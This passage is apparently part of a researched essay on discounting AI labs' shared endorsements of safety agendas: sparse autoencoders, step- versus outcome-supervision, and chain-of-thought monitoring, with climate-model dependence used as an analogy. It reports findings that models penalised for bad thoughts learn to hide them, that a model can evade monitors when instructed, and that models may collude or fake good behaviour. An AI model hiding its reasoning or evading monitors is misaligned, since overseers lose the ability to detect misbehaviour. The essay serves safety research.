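Since March 2025, Anthropic has put more emphasis on transcoders, a related method. Transcoders use sparse features to imitate a step in the model's computation, whereas SAEs only describe the activations at one point. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would transform the field either. Anthropic researchers have also used SAEs in an auditing exercise where investigators looked for a model's hidden objective. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning worked well on the same task, which made the SAE's success less impressive.

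In 2025, an OpenAI team that included Tom Dupré la Tour, a main author on the 2024 paper, used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. The team found persona-like features that control the effect. This is one of the better results for SAEs because it concerns a safety problem that researchers had only recently discovered. OpenAI's published list of teams doesn't show how much its interpretability researchers now rely on SAEs.

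Research continues outside the labs as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites recent work that uses SAEs to filter training data, improve search and make models refuse harmful requests.

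## From step-by-step supervision to chain-of-thought monitoring

In 2022 and 2023, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote in favour of rewarding AI models for sound reasoning steps as well as correct answers. In July 2025, researchers from the same three labs warned that rewarding the steps could make a model's written reasoning a poorer record of how it reached its answer. The labs agreed both times, although their advice had changed.

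### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

A language model can write out its working before it answers a maths problem. Under outcome supervision, developers reward it only for a correct final answer. Under process supervision, they reward each step that is accepted by a grader, either a person or a reward model trained to score solutions.

One of DeepMind's test problems asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled six and answered 12. Outcome supervision would fully reward this solution because 12 is correct, but a grader checking each step would reject the second step.

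The difference matters for safety because a model rewarded only for results may learn methods that people can't follow or wouldn't accept. For example, an assistant trained to maximise users' satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rewarded each action on its merits, the assistant would gain nothing from changing their later ratings.

### What each lab published

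*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches at DeepMind on primary-school maths problems. One version of the model learned to imitate full worked solutions. Another was given five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For each version they assessed, people checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems.

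| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions, with a reward model choosing among 96 attempts | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers, with a reward model choosing among 96 attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two approaches produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but the models that learned from worked solutions reasoned better. The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy. The 19.8% figure, for example, falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree on an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

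The reward models in the table were trained only on final-answer labels, yet their scores agreed more with people's judgements of the steps (85%) than with those labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be peculiar to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. They recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for other tasks. They presented the argument about manipulating users as untested.

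OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems, a stronger model and far more feedback than DeepMind's study. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, compared with fewer than 10,000 at DeepMind. The OpenAI researchers trained a reward model on their labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct. They scored each solution by multiplying those probabilities, then picked the highest-scoring of many attempts.

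The reward model trained on step-by-step labels picked correct solutions to 78.2% of the test problems, clearly outperforming one trained on final answers. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the other model. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also compared smaller reward models trained on identical ones. Step supervision again gave better results, although the labels in that comparison came from the large reward model, not people.

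DeepMind had found little difference in final answers, and OpenAI found a large one. Lightman and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the amount of feedback, because in their own data the advantage of step supervision grew as they added more. That is plausible, but the models, problems and training methods also differed.

OpenAI's experiment measured how well a grader chose between finished solutions. The researchers didn't use the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result couldn't show that step rewards make a model safer. On safety, they argued that process supervision encourages and directly rewards reasoning people can follow. They added that safer methods often reduce performance, an effect called an alignment tax, but that process supervision improved performance, which could encourage labs to adopt it.

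Anthropic had endorsed the idea two months before OpenAI's paper. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described "process-oriented learning" as possibly the best route to safe and transparent AI, at least until AI far exceeds human abilities. It argued that experts would still understand each step, because the AI would have to justify it to them, and that they could penalise steps towards deception or gathering resources. Anthropic made this case "at least on a conceptual level" and reported no experiment.

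### How independent the first agreement was

The safety argument had a common source. DeepMind's and OpenAI's papers both cite *Supervise process, not outcomes*, a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun on the website of the research organisation Ought. Uesato and colleagues wrote that the distinction between supervising process and supervising outcomes had already appeared in blog posts and informal discussion. Lightman and colleagues thanked two of the DeepMind authors, Jonathan Uesato and Francis Song, for their feedback. Anthropic's post doesn't cite a source for the idea but gives much the same reasons.

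The three endorsements therefore made nearly the same argument about whether step supervision would keep advanced AI safe. In the running example, the likelihood ratio would be nearer 2 than 8. DeepMind and OpenAI did produce separate evidence on the narrower question of whether step supervision improves mathematical reasoning, but DeepMind's main evidence concerned faulty reasoning and OpenAI's concerned correct answers. Anthropic supplied no evidence on that question.

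### Why practice changed from 2024

The joint paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) says that reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, rely heavily on outcome-based reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes a long chain of thought, and developers reward the model if the final answer is right. They don't directly reward or penalise what it writes along the way.

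Practical reasons explain much of this. A computer can check the answer to a maths problem, but OpenAI had needed people to check the steps. Uesato and colleagues had already noted that outcome training needed one to four tokens (short pieces of text) of human labelling per question, while worked solutions needed hundreds.

Automated step graders are cheaper than human graders, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their faults without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that learned step graders bring back the gaming and opacity that automatic answer checks had removed. Both papers appeared long after o1, so they show why researchers now distrust such graders, but not what the labs were thinking in 2024.

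The best-known safety evidence also came after o1. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker, a co-author of the 2023 paper, reported that penalising a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought can teach it to hide them while still misbehaving. OpenAI may have had the argument, or unpublished results, before it released o1. But judging by the published record, performance is a more likely reason for the original change than new safety evidence. The safety evidence gave labs that were already training on outcomes a reason not to train the chain of thought directly.

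Baker's result doesn't refute the earlier papers, because penalising suspicious thoughts is different from marking a step of algebra as wrong. DeepMind's 2022 advice also allowed for outcome rewards on tasks with reliable answers, which include maths. The greater change was in how the labs hoped to use the written reasoning. In 2023 they wanted to shape it so that models would think in approved ways, but by 2025 they wanted to leave it alone so that it would reveal misbehaviour.

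Commercial appeal is a weak basis for getting labs to use a safety method. OpenAI hoped step supervision would spread because it improved performance, but that same incentive gave labs a reason to switch to outcome training when it produced better results.

### What 41 authors signed

The joint paper has 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and six at the UK's AI Security Institute. The other thirteen came from companies, nonprofits and universities, including Meta, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Four more people endorsed the paper, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. According to a footnote, the paper gives the authors' views and not necessarily those of their institutions.

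Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring might work. Models may tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard tasks they may need to. The second reason comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, so the result of a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as text and reads it back. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought. People can usually read that text because models first learn to write from human language.

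Korbak and colleagues warned repeatedly that chain-of-thought monitoring could fail. A chain of thought is an incomplete record, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning. More capable models might deliberately obscure their reasoning, and more training on outcomes could make it drift away from readable English. New model designs might also let models do more of their reasoning without text. They recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety research.

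"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asks developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if the latest version's reasoning became harder to read. The paper doesn't rule out process supervision, and accepts that a large gain in safety could justify a small loss of monitorability.

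The paper has many signatories, but it is a single document and reports no experiments of its own. It relies on earlier studies by the same labs, including Baker's at OpenAI, Anthropic's hint test and a DeepMind study published eight days before. Three people who wrote the DeepMind study also signed the joint paper. Treating the joint paper as further evidence on top of those studies counts the same results twice, a mistake many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants made.

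Many of the same people also took part in both agreements. Baker co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper and was a senior author of the joint 2025 paper. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 paper and signed the joint paper while at the AI Security Institute. Sutskever and John Schulman co-wrote the 2023 paper and endorsed the joint one. Uesato, Schulman and Jan Leike, who between them had worked on both earlier papers, co-wrote Anthropic's hint test. They deserve credit for testing written reasoning after arguing for its value, and their change of emphasis is some evidence in itself. But colleagues who change their minds together provide less evidence than three labs that do so separately.

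### What labs and outsiders measured afterwards

The joint paper called for standard tests, and researchers soon began to propose some. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers easy-to-run measures of legibility (how easily a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains). In March 2026 OpenAI was the first developer to report, in a standard model release, how much better a monitor performs when it reads a model's reasoning as well as watching its actions.

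The most discouraging result came six months later, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It also stressed that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

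All three labs have tested how well a model can control the content of its own chain of thought when told to. A model that is better at this could more easily mislead a monitor, though it may never do so. The OpenAI percentages in the table come from Forkast, and the other results come from *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

| Lab | New model | Control over its chain of thought |
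|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Slightly higher than Claude Mythos Preview |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | No higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing for length |

These results disagree, as separate measurements of different models often do, and some of the disagreement may come from the labs' use of different tests. Their broader assessments are more alike. DeepMind called Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", though it found the reasoning legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. However, Anthropic's internal audits find that more powerful models less often misrepresent in their reasoning how they reached an answer, though the problem persists.

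Outsiders have done some testing. Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 frontier models and found that the models' explanations help predict their behaviour. METR has built its own monitorability benchmark, and several developers have let it read their models' raw reasoning. Another 2026 study found that models struggled to control their chains of thought, but Baker and Tomek Korbak co-wrote it, so it wasn't fully independent of the joint paper. Astra's results have since made the study's conclusion look out of date for at least one model.

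A common test would make the labs' results easier to compare, but a flaw in the test could skew all of them. Anthropic and DeepMind already both use LinuxArena, which tests whether monitors catch sabotage by AI agents. If its scenarios are unrealistically easy, both labs will overrate their monitors. It would be safer for each lab to run one shared test for comparison and another of its own design.

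### What the labs disclose

The disclosure audit checks what the labs publish, not how monitorable their models are. In the version presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, no lab reported all four monitorability indicators, though each was reported by at least one lab. Two of the indicators are whether the model's reasoning is readable and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. The other two are how much harmful behaviour a monitor catches and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitor.

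The updated version, dated November 2026, makes outside access a fifth indicator. Qualified outsiders should be able to read the raw reasoning and check relevant details of the model's design. All three labs received full marks for reporting how much the reasoning helps a monitor, and partial marks for everything else. A partial mark often means that a lab tested only one kind of task, or published the result in a research paper instead of in the model's safety report.

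Identical marks don't mean the labs have equally good evidence. They define and test readability and faithfulness differently, and outsiders can't repeat most of the tests without the raw reasoning. The audit therefore calls for a repeat with deeper access to the companies.

Astra also tested the labs' commitment to the joint paper's advice. OpenAI followed the advice to publish the unfavourable results, and calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, but it still released the model. Media reports suggested that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning before producing any text. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, Astra's design weakens the paper's argument that hard reasoning has to appear as text.

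Two of the paper's authors discussed the design in public. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Both men had signed the same recommendation to weigh monitorability when choosing a model's design, but it didn't settle what a company should do when a more capable design made monitoring harder.

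### Which part of the agreement was independent

The labs agree that readable reasoning is worth preserving mostly because they share an argument, developed by people who had worked together and set out in a joint paper. An outsider should therefore treat their agreement as roughly one piece of evidence. In the running example, that raises the probability that the agenda is good from 30% to 46%, whereas agreement among three independent labs would raise it to 77%.

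The labs' later measurements are more independent, because each lab tested its own models, mostly with its own methods. The labs also had little commercial reason to report that their newest models were harder to monitor. But these warnings should be discounted too, since all three labs were building more capable models under similar competitive pressure. Suppose each lab's warning is twice as likely if monitoring will stop working as models improve than if it will keep working. Three independent warnings would lower the 46% to 10%, but three warnings with the same cause would lower it only to 30%. The right figure is probably between the two, and a closer estimate would require giving outsiders access to the models' raw reasoning.

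## How an outside researcher can discount the agreement

Climate scientists have already measured how much their models depend on each other. Research centres around the world build climate models and run the same experiments on them, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has often averaged the results. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) points out that the groups behind the models share literature, ideas, test data and even sections of code. AI labs share most of these things too.

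### How climate scientists count their models

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how temperature or rainfall varied in their simulations. Models tended to group together if they came from the same institution, shared an atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. In *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that the next generation of models matched observations better, but that most of the newer models were strongly tied to their predecessors and some had exchanged ideas and code with other models. They argued that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed".

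Kuma and colleagues later traced the ancestry of 167 climate models and sorted them into about a dozen families. Eos reports that models in the same family tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties. The three largest families made up 52% of one international collection of models and about 70% of its successor, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024).

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, measured this similarity among 24 models. They mapped each model's errors by comparing its simulation of the years 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, and then measured how closely the error maps of different models resembled each other. They expressed the result as an effective number of models, which would be 1 if all 24 had identical errors and 24 if their errors were unrelated.

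All 24 models shared a large pattern of error. After subtracting it, Pennell and Reichler found that the models were worth only 7.5 to 9 independent ones, depending on the method. When they left the shared error in, one method gave three or four. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who worries that every source could be wrong in the same way.

Pennell and Reichler removed six models that had a close relative from the same centre or with shared code, and the effective number of independent models rose by less than 10%. Most of the dependence therefore came from similarities across the whole field rather than from closely related models.

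Ignoring such dependence leads to false precision. According to *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), a post on a blog by climate researchers, the IPCC's models would put climate sensitivity (the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) between 2.7 and 3.4 °C with 90% confidence if they were independent and scattered evenly around the truth. The post calls this range absurd.

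### Weighting models by performance and independence

Many climate studies give every model one vote. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed giving model i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)).

Here Dᵢ is the distance between the model's simulation and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j. The sum covers all the other models, and the constants σ_D and σ_S set how strict the weighting is. A model that fits the observations badly has a small numerator. The denominator is about 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for a model with one exact duplicate. The two copies then each get half the weight, so adding a copy doesn't change the result.

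Knutti and colleagues applied this weighting to Arctic sea ice. Some models simulated almost no September ice today, while others simulated more ice in 2100 than scientists observe now. The projections were inconclusive when every model counted equally, but the weighted projections pointed to a nearly ice-free September by 2100, even with moderate emissions.

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, applied a later version of the scheme to 33 models. Under high emissions, the weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, mainly because some of the models that warm the most had simulated the past badly. Independence mattered more for individual models, more than doubling the weight of one unusual model.

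To test the scheme, Brunner and colleagues treated each of 27 older models in turn as if it were the real climate, then checked whether weighting helped to predict that model's future. Weighting improved predictions by about 17% on average but made them worse in about 15% of cases, so even a carefully tested discount is sometimes a mistake.

### What carries over to three labs

The rule about duplicates applies to labs too, so a good method would give the same answer with or without a fourth company that always copied one of the other three. As with the related models Pennell and Reichler studied, leaving out Anthropic because its founders came from OpenAI wouldn't make the remaining labs independent if they all shared the same assumptions about future AI.

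Climate scientists' measurements can't be repeated for AI labs. Climate scientists can compare thousands of simulated values with observations, but each lab makes only a few decisions about agendas, and nobody yet knows which of them were right. Suppose two labs had each judged the same ten agendas and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from −0.2 to 0.86, which is consistent both with labs that ignore each other and with labs that nearly always follow the same source.

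Scoring labs' past decisions might not be enough either. Pennell and Reichler acknowledge research suggesting that a climate model's skill at simulating the present climate is a poor predictor of its skill at simulating trends. Similarly, a lab with a good record on today's AI models could be wrong about much more capable ones.

Knutti and colleagues warn that two independent models that are both close to reality will also be close to each other, so their scheme could unfairly penalise them for being similar. They thought this risk was small in their case because the models were much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other. Brunner and colleagues note that some researchers do the opposite and give more weight to models near the average, treating similarity as a sign of robustness.

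An outside researcher should base the discount on provenance, the record of which people, papers, data and experiments a judgement came from. Agreement between two labs isn't enough to justify a discount, because nobody can measure how far a lab's agenda is from the truth.

### Tracing where the endorsements came from

The researcher first writes down the exact claim, in a form that could turn out to be false. "Interpretability is promising" is too vague. "This tool finds most of the concepts that a language model uses" is better, and it is a different claim from "this tool will catch deception in models more capable than today's." Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, complain that researchers often invoke independence without defining it. The exact claim matters because two labs can be independent on one claim and connected on another. DeepMind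 and OpenAI, for example, were independent on the mathematical benefits of step-by-step supervision but connected on its safety benefits.

The researcher should next list who endorses that claim, with the date and form of each endorsement. A signature, a funded team and an experiment need separate entries, and a joint paper should appear once, however many labs its authors work for. The list should also include any labs the researcher can find that considered the agenda and declined it.

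For each endorsement, the researcher then works backwards through the four kinds of provenance in the table.

| Kind | Where to look | Sign of a shared origin |
|---|---|---|
| People | Author lists, earlier employers, mentors, acknowledgements | The same person shaped the work at both labs |
| Papers | The source cited for the central argument | Both labs rely on one paper, or on papers that repeat it |
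| Data | Benchmarks, training data, the models tested | One flaw would distort both labs' results |
| Funding | Grants, sponsors, product plans | The same funder or market rewards both labs for saying yes |

Two labs may find the same correct result separately, but if both repeat the same wrong figure, they probably took it from the same source. A lack of citations between the labs is weak evidence that they worked independently, because people often pick up ideas in conversation and forget where they heard them.

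The researcher can group endorsements that a single error could have produced. If three labs cite the same experiment, their endorsements belong in one group. If one of those labs has since repeated the experiment with its own data, the repeat belongs in a separate group, but the lab's original endorsement stays in the first.

### Agendas with different names that fail together

Endorsements can have separate origins and still depend on the same assumption. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such overlaps among seven AI safety techniques because they were interested in defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion when their failures are unrelated, but 10% when they always fail together.

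Three of the techniques are familiar from the labs' work: RLHF, debate and weak-to-strong generalization. The other four are:

- RLAIF, which replaces people's feedback with feedback from an AI that follows written principles
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs and then trains them on the combined result
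- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own

Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
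| Models start faking good behaviour early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is hardly easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

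RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. If three labs each backed a different one of these techniques, any of the five shared weaknesses could make all three fail, even though an outsider might count them as three separate bets. Debate and representation engineering would be a more varied pair, because the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalization.

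This matters most for a broad claim, such as the claim that at least one of the labs' approaches will keep advanced AI safe. A researcher assessing that claim should group techniques that have the same weaknesses, even if different labs invented them for different reasons.

The table contains Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as having no problem with deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They count a technique as having a weakness if the chance of failure isn't negligible, so two techniques can share a weakness and still fail at different times. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, so their results don't show whether chain-of-thought monitoring would fail along with the techniques they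 analysed.

### Looking for incentives, tests and dissent

The researcher can next ask whether each lab would have adopted the agenda even if it did nothing for safety, and write down what else the lab gains and loses by adopting it. If the other gains alone would have been enough, as with RLHF, the adoption is very weak evidence. An agenda that costs a lab money or embarrasses it deserves a smaller discount.

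The researcher should then look for each lab's own tests, abandoned projects and dissenters. Reports of tests like DeepMind's on sparse autoencoders may be in appendices, blog posts or replies to comments, since journals and press releases tend to report successes. A lab may also have dropped projects without announcing it, so finding no abandoned projects is only weak evidence of copying.

Even a lone dissenter is worth reading, because an employee who explains why they expect a method to fail on more capable models gives outsiders an argument they can check. Former employees can speak more freely, though they may have grievances. If nobody inside a lab seems to disagree, the researcher should consider whether staff could have safely voiced disagreement.

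### A worked example

Suppose that three labs back a new method for monitoring AI agents. A university group then tests it with its own data and its own way of measuring success, and the method works. The example needs four assumptions, none of which anyone has measured:

- The prior probability that the agenda is good is 30%.
- A lab judging alone adopts a good agenda with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3.
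- Each lab follows a shared source with probability π = 0.7.
- The university's test succeeds with probability 0.75 if the agenda is good and 0.25 if it is bad, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.

The three adoptions have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.8 instead of 8. The university used separate data and a separate method, so the researcher can multiply its ratio by this one, which gives about 8.3. Prior odds of 3 to 7 then become about 3.6 to 1, or a probability of 78%. The table compares this with two other explanations of the labs' agreement.

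| How the labs came to agree | Ratio for three adoptions | Ratio with the replication | Probability that the agenda is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 8 | 24 | 91% |
| They followed a shared source 70% of the time | 2.8 | 8.3 | 78% |
| They judged separately, but there was an even chance that the agenda helped products and all would adopt it anyway | 1.2 | 3.6 | 60% |

Agreement from the second and third labs together multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, while the university's replication multiplies them by 3. Three connected labs and one outside replication are about as convincing as three independent labs with no replication. If the university had failed to replicate the result, the probability would have dropped to 28%, slightly below where it started.

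To find out which assumption matters most, the researcher can change one at a time and keep the others fixed.

| Assumption | Values tried | Probability that the agenda is good |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 10% to 50% | 48% to 89% |
| Ratio of a successful replication | 1.5 to 6 | 64% to 88% |
| Chance that the agenda helps products | 50% to 0% | 61% to 78% |
| Following probability (π) | 0.9 to 0.3 | 74% to 88% |

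The final probability is most sensitive to the prior. This is partly because the range tried is wide, but people do disagree this much about safety agendas. The researcher should report the combined ratio of 8.3 as well as the final probability, so that readers can apply it to their own priors. The final probability is less sensitive to π, which is encouraging because π is hard to estimate. A rough judgement that the labs are closely connected is enough to rule out 91%.

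The replication's ratio depends on the claim. A ratio of 3 may be reasonable for the claim that the method works on current models. For the claim that it will work on much more capable models, a test on current ones might justify a ratio of only 1.5, and the answer would be 64%.

Knutti and colleagues set out rules for weighted climate projections that also suit this calculation. They recommend showing the unweighted result next to the weighted one, explaining the choice of measures, checking whether other reasonable choices would change the answer, and looking for signs of overconfidence. A researcher studying agreement between labs would therefore publish both 91% and 78%, with the evidence for the chosen π and the results for other values. If a small change in π reverses the result, the evidence doesn't support a firm conclusion.

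### How discounting goes wrong

People are tempted to discount only the agreement they dislike, and the researcher can guard against this by choosing π before finding out what the labs decided. Otherwise, a critic of the labs might dismiss their support for an agenda because the labs share staff, then cite their joint warnings as three independent opinions. The same discount applies when labs agree that an agenda is bad. If all three rejected it, the 30% prior would fall to 7% with independent judgments, but only to 15% with π = 0.7.

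Another error is to discount more than once for the same cause. Suppose a researcher moves from one lab to another, cites her old papers and thanks her old colleagues. Someone filling in the table of provenance could record this as three links and raise π for each. If each link had a separate 30% chance of carrying the verdict, the combined chance would be 66%, and three adoptions would raise the prior from 30% to 56%. But if all three links come from the same person's influence, π should stay at 30%, and the three adoptions raise the prior to 70%.

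Multiplying discounts together can give an absurd result. In the example, a shared source cuts the labs' likelihood ratio from 8 to 2.8, and a shared incentive cuts it from 8 to 1.2. Applying both cuts leaves a ratio of about 0.4, so support from three labs would lower the probability from 30% to 15%. The two causes overlap, because labs that adopt an agenda for its product benefit would agree even without a shared source. A calculation that includes both causes gives a ratio of 1.2, about the same as the incentive alone.

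Learning that the labs copied each other should move a researcher's estimate that the agenda is good back towards their prior, but not below it. If copying is the only problem, and a lab is at least slightly more likely to adopt good agendas than bad ones, its support can't be evidence against the agenda, though some people treat discounted agreement that way.

Agreement can count against an agenda if the labs' incentives favour bad ones. If bad agendas helped products with probability 0.6 and good ones with probability 0.4, three adoptions would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.87. Anyone who makes this argument needs evidence that what sells is worse for safety. RLHF can reward flattery, which might be such a case.

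The blog post *Paper: Models lead to overly confident climate predictions* (2010) misused Pennell and Reichler's paper in this way. Pennell and Reichler had concluded that climate predictions may be overconfident, so actual warming could be further from the average prediction in either direction. The post reported this finding, then claimed that observations showed far less warming than the models had predicted. Dependence between models is not evidence for that claim. When other researchers weighted the models, projected Arctic ice loss became faster and projected global warming became smaller.

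A researcher who discounts the agreement too heavily risks ignoring good experiments. The discount applies to a lab's decision to adopt someone else's agenda, and the researcher should judge the lab's later tests by their methods.

### What labs could publish

Climate scientists could measure how much their models depend on each other because the modelling centres ran common experiments and put the results in a shared archive. AI labs could do something similar for their research decisions.

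The most useful record would be a dated list of the agendas each lab considered, including those it rejected, so that outsiders could see how often the labs disagree. For each decision, the lab could briefly note who proposed the agenda, which evidence persuaded it and what it expected to gain besides safety.

Labs could state before each test which result would make them stop, and later report failed tests and abandoned projects in enough detail for other labs to avoid the same mistakes. Published work could include a provenance statement listing shared datasets, outside advisers, and authors who had worked on the same agenda at another lab.

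More ambitiously, several labs could rate the same list of proposals before seeing each other's ratings. This would prevent them from copying each other's choices, but they could still rely on the same papers. Over the years it would also produce the repeated verdicts that outsiders lack. With 100 verdicts and a measured correlation of 0.49, Karge's formula for the case where the labs and their source are equally reliable would probably put π between about 0.57 and 0.79. Outsiders would still have to wait until they knew which proposals were good, because otherwise they would mistake shared competence for copying.

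Labs have reasons not to publish the agendas they rejected, since a list could reveal unreleased results or help a rival plan its research. They could instead give their records of these decisions to an outside body that publishes them after a fixed delay. Labs should deposit each record when they make the decision and be unable to withdraw it, or the archive would mostly contain decisions that turned out well.
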